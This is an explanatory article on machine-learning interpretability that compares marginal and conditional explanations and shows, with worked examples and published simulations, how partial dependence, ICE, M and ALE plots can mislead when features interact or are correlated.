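# Marginal and conditional explanations of machine-learning models, and what partial dependence and pairwise plots can hide

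## What marginal and conditional explanations are

A machine-learning model takes the values of several input variables, called features, and returns an output such as a price, a probability of default or a risk score. Many models combine their features in ways too complicated to understand from a formula, so people who use these models or are accountable for them turn to explanation methods, which describe how the output varies with the features. Marginal and conditional explanations are two families of these methods that differ in how they treat the features not being examined.

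Most models cannot run on part of an input, so an analyst who studies one feature must also supply values for the others. To see what age does in a model of age, income and blood pressure, for example, the analyst can set age to 70 but still needs values for income and blood pressure. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 existing methods that simulate removing features. These methods replace the missing values in more than a dozen ways, including with zeros and blurred patches of an image. A marginal explanation uses incomes and blood pressures from the whole data set, regardless of age. A conditional explanation uses only those that occur with an age of 70.

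### Dependence in the data, interaction in the model

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that a common way of scoring the importance of pregnancy, in a model that also includes gender, evaluates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. An invented dataset of 100 people with two features, "sex" and "pregnant", illustrates this.

| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
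|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The four inner cells of the table give the joint distribution, or how often each combination of feature values occurs. The totals in the margins give the marginal distributions, or how often each value of one feature occurs regardless of the other feature. Half of these people are women, and a tenth are pregnant. A conditional distribution comes from a single row or column. Among pregnant people, 100 per cent are women, compared with about 44 per cent (40 out of 90) among people who are not pregnant.

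Knowing whether someone is pregnant changes what to expect about their sex, so the two features are dependent. This dependence is in the data, regardless of whether anyone fits a model to them. A model has an interaction when the effect of one feature on its output changes with the value of another. Suppose a model returns 0.2 for anyone who is not pregnant, 0.6 for a pregnant woman and 0.1 for a pregnant man. Changing "pregnant" from no to yes raises the output by 0.4 for a woman and lowers it by 0.1 for a man, so the two features interact in this model.

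*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) formally defines a function as having an interaction if it is not a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude interact, because they are of limited use alone but highly predictive together, when they fix the exact location. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone but adds little once the model has the coordinates, because it depends on them.

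Interactions and dependence between features are easy to confuse because their effects can look the same or cancel out. König and colleagues compare two artificial data sets. In the first, the outcome is X1 + X2 and the features are uncorrelated. In the second, the outcome is X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both, each feature alone accounts for half of the variation in the outcome, and the pair accounts for all of it. The overlap between the features in the second data set offsets what the interaction adds, so measuring how well every subset of features predicts the outcome would not distinguish the two data sets.

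For the 100 people in the table, the rule "0.2, plus 0.4 if pregnant" reproduces every prediction of the pregnancy model. That rule is additive, so the model's interaction appears only in the one cell with no people in it. König and colleagues measure interaction by what remains after the best additive approximation over the actual data distribution, and by that measure this model has none. The dependence between features can therefore affect whether an interaction counts.

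### The two replacement rules

Write f for the model, S for the features that the analyst holds at chosen values x_S, and C for all the others. Capital X stands for values that vary as they do in the data, and E for an average. The marginal rule is

E[f(x_S, X_C)], with X_C drawn from its marginal distribution,

and the conditional rule is

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average prediction among cases in which the features in S really have the values x_S.

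Let S be "pregnant". When S is set to yes, the marginal rule treats all 100 people as pregnant and leaves their sex unchanged. The prediction is 0.6 for the fifty women and 0.1 for the fifty men, so the average is 0.35. The conditional rule averages only over the people who are pregnant, all of them women, and gives 0.6. When S is set to no, both rules give 0.2. Pregnancy therefore raises the prediction by 0.15 under the marginal rule and by 0.4 under the conditional rule.

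Half of the weight in the marginal result of 0.35 falls on 0.1, the model's output for pregnant men, which no data support. The marginal calculation extrapolates, meaning that it evaluates the model at feature combinations on which the model had little or no training data. Fitting penalises errors only on the training cases, so a different learning algorithm might have produced 0.9 for pregnant men and still matched the first model on every real person. The marginal result would then be 0.75, while the conditional result would still be 0.6.

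The marginal rule can also produce cases that are unlikely rather than impossible. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight, where the marginal rule at a height of 2 metres may include a body weight below 50 kilograms. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, explains that when two features depend strongly on each other, the marginal distribution of the second is much wider than its conditional distribution at any given value of the first, so the marginal rule includes combinations where there are no data. Hooker and Mentch argue that it takes both dependent features and a flexible learning method to produce misleading results. A linear model is not flexible in this sense, because its slope is the same in regions without data as in regions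 with plenty.

The conditional rule also has a weakness, because it can show an effect for a feature the model does not use. Suppose another model ignores pregnancy and returns 0.6 for every woman and 0.2 for every man. The marginal rule gives 0.4 whether "pregnant" is yes or no, so it correctly shows no effect. The conditional rule gives 0.6 for yes. For no, it averages 40 women at 0.6 and 50 men at 0.2, which comes to about 0.38. Pregnancy therefore appears to raise the prediction by 0.22, but the difference comes entirely from sex, which is correlated with pregnancy in the data. The marginal figure of 0.35 in the first model is also defensible, because it reflects how the model treats unlikely inputs. If a clerk mistypes a record and enters a pregnant man, that model will return 0.1.

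The marginal and conditional rules give the same result when the features are independent. The conditional rule sums f(x_S, c), weighted by the probability of c given x_S, over every value c that the other features can take. The marginal rule is the same sum with the plain probability of c as the weight. Independence means that these two probabilities are equal for every c, so the sums are equal for any model. For example, if we replace pregnancy with left-handedness, with 5 of the men and 5 of the women left-handed, and keep the outputs of 0.6 and 0.1, then making everyone left-handed gives an average of 0.35, and so does averaging over the ten actual left-handers.

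Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, state this agreement as a theorem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and write that the two rules agree only when the features are independent, which is too strong as a claim about every model. Independence guarantees agreement for all models, but without it, agreement depends on the model. A model with a constant output gives the same result under both rules on any data, and a linear model does so whenever knowing x_S does not change the average values of the other features.

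The marginal and conditional rules can agree on a feature that interacts with another and differ on one that doesn't. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4. X2 and X3 are each −1 or +1 with equal chance, X4 scatters around the value of X3, and X1 is independent of everything else. X1 interacts with X2, since raising X1 by one unit adds 3 or subtracts 3 depending on the sign of X2. Yet both rules, applied to X1 alone, give an average effect of zero. X4 interacts with nothing, but its marginal effect is 2·x4, while its conditional effect is 2·x4 plus the expected value of X3 given x4. At x4 = 1, the marginal effect is 2 and the conditional effect is about 2.76.

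The usual version of the marginal rule draws X_C from the data as a block, so one real person's income comes with the same person's blood pressure. This preserves the dependence among the replaced features and breaks only their link to the features in S. Covert and colleagues list stricter variants, including Quantitative Input Influence, which draws each replaced feature separately and so also breaks the dependence among them. Some other methods use a single reference value instead of a distribution. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, for a linear model, using the mean as the reference gives exactly the marginal result.

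### Whole model or single case

Both marginal and conditional explanations can describe either a single prediction or the model's behaviour over a whole data set. Covert and colleagues treat how a method removes features and which behaviour it explains as independent dimensions, and methods exist for all four combinations.

The first pregnancy model's average prediction over the 100 people is 0.24. The single case is one of the ten pregnant women, for whom the model predicts 0.6.

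| | Whole model | Single case |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Partial dependence (PD) plot: at "pregnant", the average over all 100 people is 0.35 | Marginal Shapley values: learning "pregnant" first moves the prediction from 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Conditional | M plot: at "pregnant", the average over the 10 pregnant people is 0.6 | Conditional Shapley values: learning "pregnant" first moves the prediction from 0.24 to 0.6 |

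A PD plot shows how the marginal average changes with a feature's value, and an M plot does the same for the conditional average. Shapley values divide one prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. The table shows one step in one order. After that step, "woman" still contributes 0.25 in the marginal row but nothing in the conditional row, where anyone who knows that the person is pregnant already knows her sex.

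### Names that mislead

A method's name is a poor guide to which rule it follows. The worst case is "marginal plot", which Apley uses for M plots. These follow the conditional rule, but he notes that others also use the term for PD plots, for instance in the R package gbm. Both uses make sense, because a PD plot averages over a marginal distribution, while an M plot ignores the other features, which amounts to working with the joint distribution of the outcome and one feature after averaging the rest away. In the teaching slides *Marginal Effect (ME)*, Sokol warns that this name also suggests the marginal distribution, although the method relies on the conditional one. Game theorists use "marginal" in another sense, where a "marginal contribution" is what a feature adds when it joins a group of features, under either rule.

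*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, whose name can cause the opposite confusion. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the case's other features stay fixed. Despite the word "conditional", the procedure does not check whether the resulting combinations occur. In the pregnancy model, each of the 50 men has an ICE curve that goes from 0.2 at "not pregnant" to 0.1 at "pregnant", and each of the 50 women has one that goes from 0.2 to 0.6. The PD plot is the average of these 100 curves and goes from 0.2 to 0.35. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that both kinds of plot create "absurd data points" when features are correlated.

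*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal version of Shapley values "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". These names are clearer, provided the reader remembers that the analyst intervenes by changing a number at the model's input. The textbook chapter on PD plots likewise notes that the relationship is causal for the model, but not necessarily for the world. "SHAP", the name of the most widely used family of Shapley methods, does not specify either version. Covert and colleagues note that its originators defined it with the conditional distribution, while the standard software uses the marginal one by default.

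### What the user wants to know

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the application. Their first example is a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know what the model computes and which entries on the form would have to change. A feature that the model doesn't use should get no credit, even if it is closely correlated with one that the model does use, and this is a reason to use the marginal rule.

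The other example comes from cancer research. Biologists measure the activity of many genes in patients with leukaemia to find out which genes are associated with the response to a drug. They aren't interested in the particular model, which may have picked one gene from a correlated group more or less by accident, and they would rather see credit spread over the group. The conditional rule suits them better because they want to learn about relationships in the data. However, it averages the model's predictions, not the outcomes themselves, so its results apply to patients only as far as the model predicts well. The results also don't show what would happen if the biologists altered a gene's activity.

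People also ask why a particular case came out as it did, and this question alone doesn't determine which rule to use. A patient told that her risk is 0.6 may want to know which of her entries affected the model's output, or which characteristics of people like her are associated with high risk. If an auditor is looking at a flagged record that reads "man, pregnant", the explanation has to be the combination, since half of the people in the data are men and a tenth are pregnant, but nobody is both.

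## Drawing a partial dependence plot and how it misleads

A partial dependence (PD) plot applies the marginal rule at a series of values of one feature and joins the resulting averages with a line. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced these plots to interpret boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, but they work with any model that returns predictions. The procedure is short:

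1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Write the first grid value into that feature's column in every row of the data, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows.
4. Average the predictions. This average is the height of the curve at that grid value.
5. Do the same for every other grid value.

With N rows, and x_{i,C} for the other features of row i, Friedman's formula is

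PD(x_S) = (1/N) · Σ f(x_S, x_{i,C}), summed over i = 1 to N.

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat as 200 + 12·area − 2·age, and the data contain three flats in buildings that are 50, 10 and 30 years old. Setting every area to 40 square metres gives rents of 580, 660 and 620, with an average of 620. Setting every area to 60 gives an average of 860. The curve rises by 12 per square metre, which is the model's coefficient for area.

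Many programs space the grid values equally, but *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends using quantiles of the feature instead. For a feature with a few extreme values, such as income, an equally spaced grid puts many of its points in the gap between the ordinary cases and the outliers.

Each grid value requires one prediction per row, so 50 grid values and 10,000 rows require half a million predictions. For decision trees, Friedman gives a shortcut that doesn't use the data again. At splits on the plotted feature, it follows the branch that matches the grid value. At splits on other features, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training cases that took it. When features are dependent, the result can differ from the formula's, because the fractions count only the cases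 that reached the split. In the pregnancy data, suppose a tree splits on pregnancy first and then, for people who are not pregnant, predicts 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men. At "not pregnant", the shortcut gives the conditional answer of about 0.38 instead of the marginal 0.4.

### What the plot recovers exactly

If the model is a sum, f = g(x_S) + h(x_C), the PD curve is g shifted by a constant, the mean of h. If the model is a product, f = g(x_S)·h(x_C), the curve is g multiplied by the mean of h. Both results follow from simple algebra and hold however strongly the features depend on one another. An M plot lacks this property because it mixes in the effects of correlated features.

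PD plots work best on models like the one Friedman fitted to questionnaires from 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model predicts income from 13 other answers. Friedman used trees with a single split, so each tree depends on one feature and their sum is additive. The PD plots therefore describe the model completely. Keeping it additive lost little accuracy. Its average error was 0.60 of the error from always predicting the median, against 0.59 for trees with 21 leaves. For a second data set, on the chemistry of 13,317 garnets, the same comparison gave 0.58 and 0.46. The additive model misses some structure in the garnet data, and one-feature PD plots of the better model will miss it too. Comparing the two kinds of model before drawing a plot can reveal this problem.

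For models that are neither sums nor products, Friedman considers the average useful if the dependence on the other features is "not too strong". "Dependence" is an unfortunate word here, because he means interaction in the model, and dependence in the data causes a separate problem.

### Opposite effects that average to zero

Suppose f = x1·x2, where x2 is +1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half. Setting x1 to 3 gives a prediction of 3 for one half and −3 for the other, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 at every other value of x1, so the PD plot is a flat line, even though raising x1 by one unit changes every prediction by one unit. The rule for products still holds, because it multiplies x1 by the mean of x2, which is zero here. If x2 were +1 in 60 per cent of cases, the plot would have a slope of 0.2, although the slope for each case is either 1 or −1.

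Goldstein and colleagues used a simulation of this kind to show the need for ICE curves. They drew 1,000 cases with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome as

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1(X3 ≥ 0) + noise,

where 1(X3 ≥ 0) is 1 if X3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The slope of X2 is +5 in about half of the cases and −5 in the rest. The researchers fitted boosted trees and found that the PD plot for X2 showed no meaningful relationship, although a plain scatterplot of Y against X2 did.

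The formula also gives X3 a flat PD plot, because the outcome shifts by 10·X2 when X3 crosses zero, and this shift averages to zero. Only X1 has a sloping plot, but it moves the outcome by 0.4 over its whole range, while X2 moves it by 10. Ranking the three features by their PD plots would therefore put the weakest one first. The problem does not come from the learning method, since Molnar and colleagues found the same near-flat plot with slightly different coefficients and a random forest, which averages many trees.

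Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clinical trial of 156 patients with depression, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Their model predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other characteristics. The PD plot for treatment was flat, but switching a patient's treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, depending on the patient, a span of almost a fifth of the observed range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

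Nobody observed the same patient under both treatments, and with so few patients the differences could be noise. To test this, the researchers generated artificial data sets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, refitted the model to each, and placed the real ICE plot among 19 artificial ones. The real plot was easy to pick out, whereas a random guess would find it one time in 20. A PD plot can therefore show no average effect even when the model predicts different effects for different real cases.

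### Reading ICE curves

If a feature's ICE curves are parallel, the model is additive in that feature and the PD curve has the same shape as each of them. If they fan out or cross, the feature interacts with at least one other. Colouring the curves by a second feature is a quick way to find out which.

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare by eye. A centred ICE plot deals with this by subtracting from each curve its own value at a reference point x*, usually the feature's minimum or maximum:

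f(x_S, x_{i,C}) − f(x*, x_{i,C}).

With the minimum as the reference, every curve starts at zero, and its height at the right-hand edge is the total change in the prediction for that case. Goldstein and colleagues drew both versions for a random forest that predicts house prices in districts of Boston from the age of the homes and other features. The PD curve was largely flat, but the centred curves spread out in both directions, with differences of up to about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices rose with age in districts where homes have many rooms and fell in the others.

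Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that ICE plots with too many curves become unreadable, and that differences between curves may come from noise or overfitting. Plotting a random sample of the curves, with a thick PD curve over them, is usually enough to reveal a cancellation.

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, compute a score from ICE curves for engineers who have to rank many design variables. An existing score is the standard deviation of the PD curve, which is zero when the curve is flat. They instead average the standard deviations of the ICE curves. In the example f = x1·x2, if x1 has a standard deviation of 1, the PD score is 0 and the ICE score is 1. They consider a misleadingly flat profile a serious hazard in safety-critical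 work.

People still read flat plots as "no effect". *On the Global Feature Importance for Interpretable and Trustworthy Heat Demand Forecasting* (Zdravković, 2025) states that a flat PD plot "implies little or no effect" and uses the variance of the PD values as a measure of importance. The paper's model forecasts hourly heat use in a district-heating system. Its PD plot was mostly flat for the heat delivered at the same hour of the previous day, even though splits on that feature improved the model's accuracy by far the most. Zdravković notices the contradiction and resolves it with ICE curves, which differ widely between cases, but a reader who applied the definition to the PD plot alone would have been misled about the feature's importance.

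In current guidance for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a PD plot can mislead when interactions are strong. They recommend adding ICE curves or drawing separate PD plots for groups defined by a second feature, and they advise against PD plots when features are highly correlated.

### Averaging predictions where there are no data

The heat-demand model has many correlated features, because its inputs include the heat delivered in each of the preceding 23 hours. Overwriting one of those hours without changing the neighbouring hours produces heating records that no building would generate. Zdravković's abstract nonetheless lists partial dependence among methods that avoid unrealistic data.

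Apley shows how far off a PD plot can be, using a simulation where the true effects are known. The 200 cases lie along the line x2 = x1, roughly between 0 and 1, with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to both features, so the data fill a narrow diagonal strip and leave two corners of the square empty. The outcome is exactly x1 + x2², so the true effect is a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2. A PD plot of this formula would recover both effects because the formula is a sum. Apley instead fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves, about the best number according to cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out cases. At small values, the tree's PD curve was much too high for x1 and much too low for x2.

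This happens because of how trees predict where there is no data. A tree cuts the square into rectangles and returns one value in each, set by the training cases inside it. A rectangle that extends into an empty corner gets its value from cases on the diagonal. To plot x1 at 0.2, the calculation pairs 0.2 with every x2 in the data, including values near 0.9. The true outcome at (0.2, 0.9) would be 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. But if the rectangle containing that point is a horizontal band stretching left from the diagonal, its value comes from cases near (0.9, 0.9), where the outcome is about 1.71.

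An extreme case shows why the errors are largest at the ends. A model that ignores x1 and returns x2 + x2² would still explain about 98.5 per cent of the variation in the outcome, because the two features are almost equal in the data. Its PD plot for x1 would be flat, and so too high by 0.5 at x1 = 0 and too low by 0.5 at x1 = 1. In the middle, overestimates for large x2 cancel underestimates for small x2. Its plot for x2 would have the opposite errors, because the model attributes the effect of x1 to x2. Apley's tree erred in the same directions at the low end.

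In a second simulation, Apley added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and fitted small neural networks, with ten hidden units, to 50 freshly drawn data sets of 200 cases. The networks predicted about as well as possible. In cross-validation they explained between 0.965 and 0.975 of the variation, and the theoretical value for a perfect model was 0.972. But many of their PD plots were too inaccurate to be useful. The training data constrain a network's output only along the strip. In the corners, the output depends on the noise in the sample and the details of the fitting, so each new data set gives a different surface there, and the PD plot includes the corners in its average. Cross-validation can't detect this, because the held-out cases also lie in the strip.

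Correlation makes the plot misleading in this way only when the model is flexible, as Hooker and Mentch argue. In *PDP and Correlated Features*, Kronseder ran a simulation 20 times with an additive outcome and two features correlated at 0.9. The linear model's PD plots hardly varied across runs and matched the true effects.

Grömping (2020) measured the difference between linear and flexible models in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*. The simulation used 2,000 cases and the true function 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2. The last two columns of the table give the mean squared error over a grid that covers the whole range of both features, including the empty corners.

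| Model | Variation explained in the data, correlation −0.9 | Grid error, correlation 0 | Grid error, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with the correct terms | 96.2% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Random forest, one random feature per split | 95.3% | 84 | 336 |
| Random forest, both features at every split | 95.3% | 32 | 133 |

The two forests are indistinguishable on the data, but one has two and a half times the other's error over the grid. Some of that error would occur without correlation, because the corners of the grid are sparse even when the features are independent. Correlation multiplied the grid error by about four in both forests. The PD plot for x2 has a slope of 0.5 with the true function, but it was almost flat for the first forest at a correlation of −0.9.

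### Why ICE curves do not solve this

ICE curves show each case separately instead of averaging, but they use the same artificial points as the PD plot, so they don't fix extrapolation. In Grömping's first forest, the curves tend to rise slightly near each case's real value of x2 and fall elsewhere. The rising parts are supported by data, but they are a minority at every value of x2, so averaging hides them. The flat PD plot here comes from extrapolation, and someone who looked only at the ICE curves would conclude that x2 mostly lowers the prediction.

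Extrapolation can also bend curves in ways that look like real effects. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a neural network to quality ratings of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating fell and then rose as pH increased. The researchers marked each wine's real pH with a dot on its curve, and the rising stretch had no dots. They think the rise probably came from the network carrying over the trend among stronger wines.

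Guidance on this problem is still incomplete. Padmanabhan and colleagues list correlated features as a reason not to use PD plots. They do not repeat the warning in their section on ICE plots, although they advise readers in general to stay within the observed data.

### Checking whether the data support the plot

The oldest check is a rug, a row of small marks along the horizontal axis that show where the feature's values lie. Friedman marked the deciles, the points that divide the cases into tenths. A density curve can be used instead. Either one shows thin tails and gaps in the plotted feature, but not an empty corner in the joint distribution of two features, because it covers one feature at a time. In Apley's simulation, for example, the rug for x1 is evenly filled from end to end.

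A second check measures, at each grid value, the share of the N altered rows that have no real case within a threshold distance, after the features are put on a common scale. A reasonable threshold is the distance within which 95 per cent of real cases have another real case. The shares can go in a strip under the plot. In the pregnancy data, the share is 50 per cent at "pregnant", because the altered rows include 50 pregnant men, and zero at "not pregnant". In Apley's data, if points with x2 within 0.15 of x1 count as near a real case, the share is roughly 70 per cent in the middle of the plot and 85 per cent at either end.

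With dozens of features, almost every point is far from every other, so the distance should include only the plotted feature and the few others that the model relies on and that depend on the plotted feature. A high share of unsupported points is a warning but doesn't prove an error, since the linear models in the simulations above had just as many and were right.

The third check is to draw each ICE curve as a solid line only over values that occur among similar cases, and to dash or omit it elsewhere. In the pregnancy data, the curves for men would be solid at "not pregnant" and stop there. For correlated pairs of features, Grömping recommends a simpler version, which divides the cases into groups by the second feature and draws a PD curve for each group over that group's range of the first feature. In data on 392 car models, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90,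 so hardly any car has a large engine and little power. When the cars are divided into five groups by horsepower, predicted fuel economy falls steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and stays fairly level among the most powerful.

Grömping advises against averaging the solid parts of the ICE curves into a new, supported PD curve. In Apley's data, only cases with low x2 would contribute at low x1, and only cases with high x2 at high x1. The average would become an M plot, rising approximately as x1 + x1² instead of x1 because it would include the effect of x2.

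It also helps to refit the model. Molnar and colleagues suggest computing the PD plot for several fits when the aim is to learn about the data rather than one particular model. This would have immediately revealed the problem with Apley's neural networks. Agreement between refits offers only limited reassurance, because a learning method may extrapolate in the same wrong way every time.

### Whether the plot is at fault

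Grömping attributes the distortions in the forests' PD plots to the forests themselves, which predict poorly in the empty corners. With a model that is correct everywhere, the PD curve for x2 in her example is 210 + 0.5·x2 whatever the correlation between the features. She calls PD plots "the only conceptually convincing" effect plot of those she compares. On this view, an accurate plot should show the flaws in the model's predictions.

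This is right as a claim about the fitted function, because Apley's tree does return those high values in the upper-left corner and its PD curve is their exact average. Apley instead judges the curve against the formula that generated the data. Molnar and colleagues accept extrapolation when the aim is to see how a model reacts to unusual inputs, but someone who uses the same plot to learn how the outcome changes with x1 gets a wrong answer.

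The defence is less convincing for the average itself. At x1 = 0, about 85 per cent of the weight in Apley's example falls on inputs that the model would almost never receive. Even a reader who cares only about the model would rarely choose those weights. The 50 neural networks would be nearly interchangeable in use, yet their plots disagree. Grömping points out that the plot can use the population to which the model will be applied instead of the training data. That helps if the population has changed, but the calculation still breaks the link between the plotted feature and the others, whatever data it uses.

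In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Grömping acknowledges a "severe extrapolation problem" for flexible models with correlated features, and recommends showing PD plots only with ICE curves and points marking the actual predictions. She adds that such models should be used with great care, or not at all, for people who are unusual compared with the training data.

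## Choosing an effect plot when features depend on one another

Several alternatives to the PD plot evaluate the model at feature combinations closer to those in the data. This avoids much of the extrapolation, but some of these plots mix the effects of correlated features, and others are harder to read.

### M plots

An M plot applies the conditional rule to one feature. Few cases share exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so the estimate uses a neighbourhood of cases with similar values:

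M(x_S) = (1/n) · Σ f(x_S, x_{i,C}), summed over the n cases whose own value is close to x_S.

A PD plot averages the model's predictions over all N cases, whereas a conditional plot averages only over cases in a neighbourhood of the feature value being plotted. A wide neighbourhood blurs the curve, and a narrow one leaves too few cases for a stable average. Apley notes that analysts usually replace the plain average with a smoother.

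Restricting the average avoids most of the extrapolation. However, the cases in one neighbourhood now differ from those in another on every feature that depends on the plotted one. Take the rent model from the previous section, 200 + 12·area − 2·age, and six flats where the larger flats are in older buildings:

| Area (square metres) | 32 | 40 | 48 | 52 | 60 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of building (years) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
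| Predicted rent | 564 | 640 | 716 | 724 | 800 | 876 |

The three smaller flats have a mean area of 40 square metres and a mean predicted rent of 640, while the three larger ones have means of 60 and 800. An M plot with these two neighbourhoods rises by 8 per square metre, although the model's coefficient for area is 12. The larger flats are in buildings that are 40 years older on average, which reduces the difference in mean predicted rent from 240 to 160.

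Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it does not shrink with more data. For f = x1 + x2², the M plot of x1 is x1 + E[X2² | X1 = x1]. In Apley's simulation with this function, the M plots of the two features were close to each other, although the features' true effects differ. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation to use M plots for reading off effects. M plots do correctly show the model's average prediction when only one feature is known. An estate agent who knows only a flat's area and wants the model's average predicted rent for such flats should use 8 per square metre.

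### When the outcome has nothing to do with the feature

An M plot can be flat when the PD plot is not. Suppose people step on a scale fully dressed, and a model predicts their body weight from the reading and the weight of their clothes. The best model subtracts the weight of the clothes from the reading. If heavier people do not wear heavier clothes, the weight of the clothes alone does not help predict body weight, but subtracting it removes an error from the reading. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable.

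The PD plot for clothes falls by one kilogram for each kilogram of clothing, because we raise the weight of the clothes while keeping the reading fixed. The M plot is flat because people whose clothes weigh a kilogram more also have readings a kilogram higher on average, and the two changes cancel.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for a two-class classifier. The first feature is a signal plus noise, and the second is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. The best possible linear classifier gives the second feature a weight that offsets the shared noise. The PD plot for the second feature therefore has a slope whenever the two noises are correlated, while the M plot is zero.

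Wilming and colleagues count this against PD plots, because they call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. That definition suits a scientist looking for features to investigate further, but it excludes too much. If x1 and x2 are independent and each is +1 or −1 at random, neither is associated with the outcome x1·x2, although together they determine it. The PD plot for clothes is also correct about the model, since someone who overstates the weight of their clothes by a kilogram will get a prediction that is a kilogram too low. Wilming and colleagues analyze only a linear problem with two features and do not consider interactions.

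### ALE plots

Apley designed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid both the extrapolation of PD plots and the bias of M plots. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For every case in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the interval's lower end and once at its upper end. Leave the case's other features alone.
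3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences over the cases in the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

If z_0, z_1, … are the ends of the intervals and n_k is the number of cases in interval k, the height of the curve at x before the shift is

Σ (1/n_k) · Σ [f(z_k, x_{i,C}) − f(z_{k−1}, x_{i,C})],

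where the inner sum covers the cases in interval k and the outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains x.

The six flats fall into two intervals, 30 to 50 and 50 to 70 square metres. For the smallest flat, the model predicts a rent of 540 at 30 square metres and 780 at 50, a difference of 240. For the second flat, the predictions are 520 and 760, and the difference is also 240 for every other flat across its own interval. The curve therefore rises from 0 at 30 square metres to 240 at 50 and 480 at 70. Its slope is 12 per square metre, which is the model's coefficient. Apley's version of the last step assigns each flat the curve's height at the upper end of its interval. Subtracting the mean of those heights, 360, gives a final curve that runs from −360 through −120 to 120.

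The age of the building drops out because each difference compares a flat with itself. An M plot compares different flats. For f = x1 + x2², the calculation for one case is

(z_k + x_{i,2}²) − (z_{k−1} + x_{i,2}²) = z_k − z_{k−1},

and the effect of x2 has gone before any averaging takes place. The same cancellation happens in every additive model, however strongly the features depend on one another. An ALE plot for the dressed people on the scale therefore slopes downwards for clothes, just as the PD plot does. A PD plot also compares each case with itself, but it moves every case across the whole range, so it would put the largest flat, in a 70-year-old building, at 30 square metres. In the simulations where PD plots of a tree and of many neural networks went badly wrong, Apley's ALE plots stayed close to the true effects.

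Apley and Jingyu Zhu also compare the two plots on real data. They fitted a neural network to 17,393 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with 11 features that include both the temperature and the feels-like temperature. In the PD plot, predicted rentals keep rising with the feels-like temperature, even beyond 40 °C, while in the ALE plot they rise until about 26 °C and then fall. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE plot because few people want to cycle in great heat. Their argument is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true effect here.

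ALE plots also need less computation than PD plots. An ALE plot takes two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals, so 10,000 rows require 20,000 predictions. A PD plot with 50 grid values would require 500,000. The difference hardly matters for a single feature and a fast model. On the bike data, with 100 intervals or grid values, a laptop took less than a second for an ALE plot and about five seconds for a PD plot.

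Apley warns against reading either curve as a forecast of what happens when one feature moves across its whole range and the others stay fixed. The curve for the six flats rises by 480 from 30 to 70 square metres, but no flat contributes to both halves of that rise. The first half comes from flats in newer buildings and the second from flats in older ones.

### Three answers for the same interaction

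M plots misstate feature effects even for additive models. PD and ALE plots differ from each other only when the model has an interaction and the features are dependent. The simplest example is f = x1·x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ.

The PD plot is flat, as it was when x2 could only be +1 or −1. The M plot shows x1 times the mean of x2 among cases with that value of x1. This mean is ρ·x1, so the plot shows ρ·x1². The ALE plot adds up the model's average slopes with respect to x1. The slope is x2, which averages ρ·z among cases where x1 equals z, so adding up the slopes gives ½ρ·x1². Centring then subtracts ½ρ because x1² has a mean of 1.

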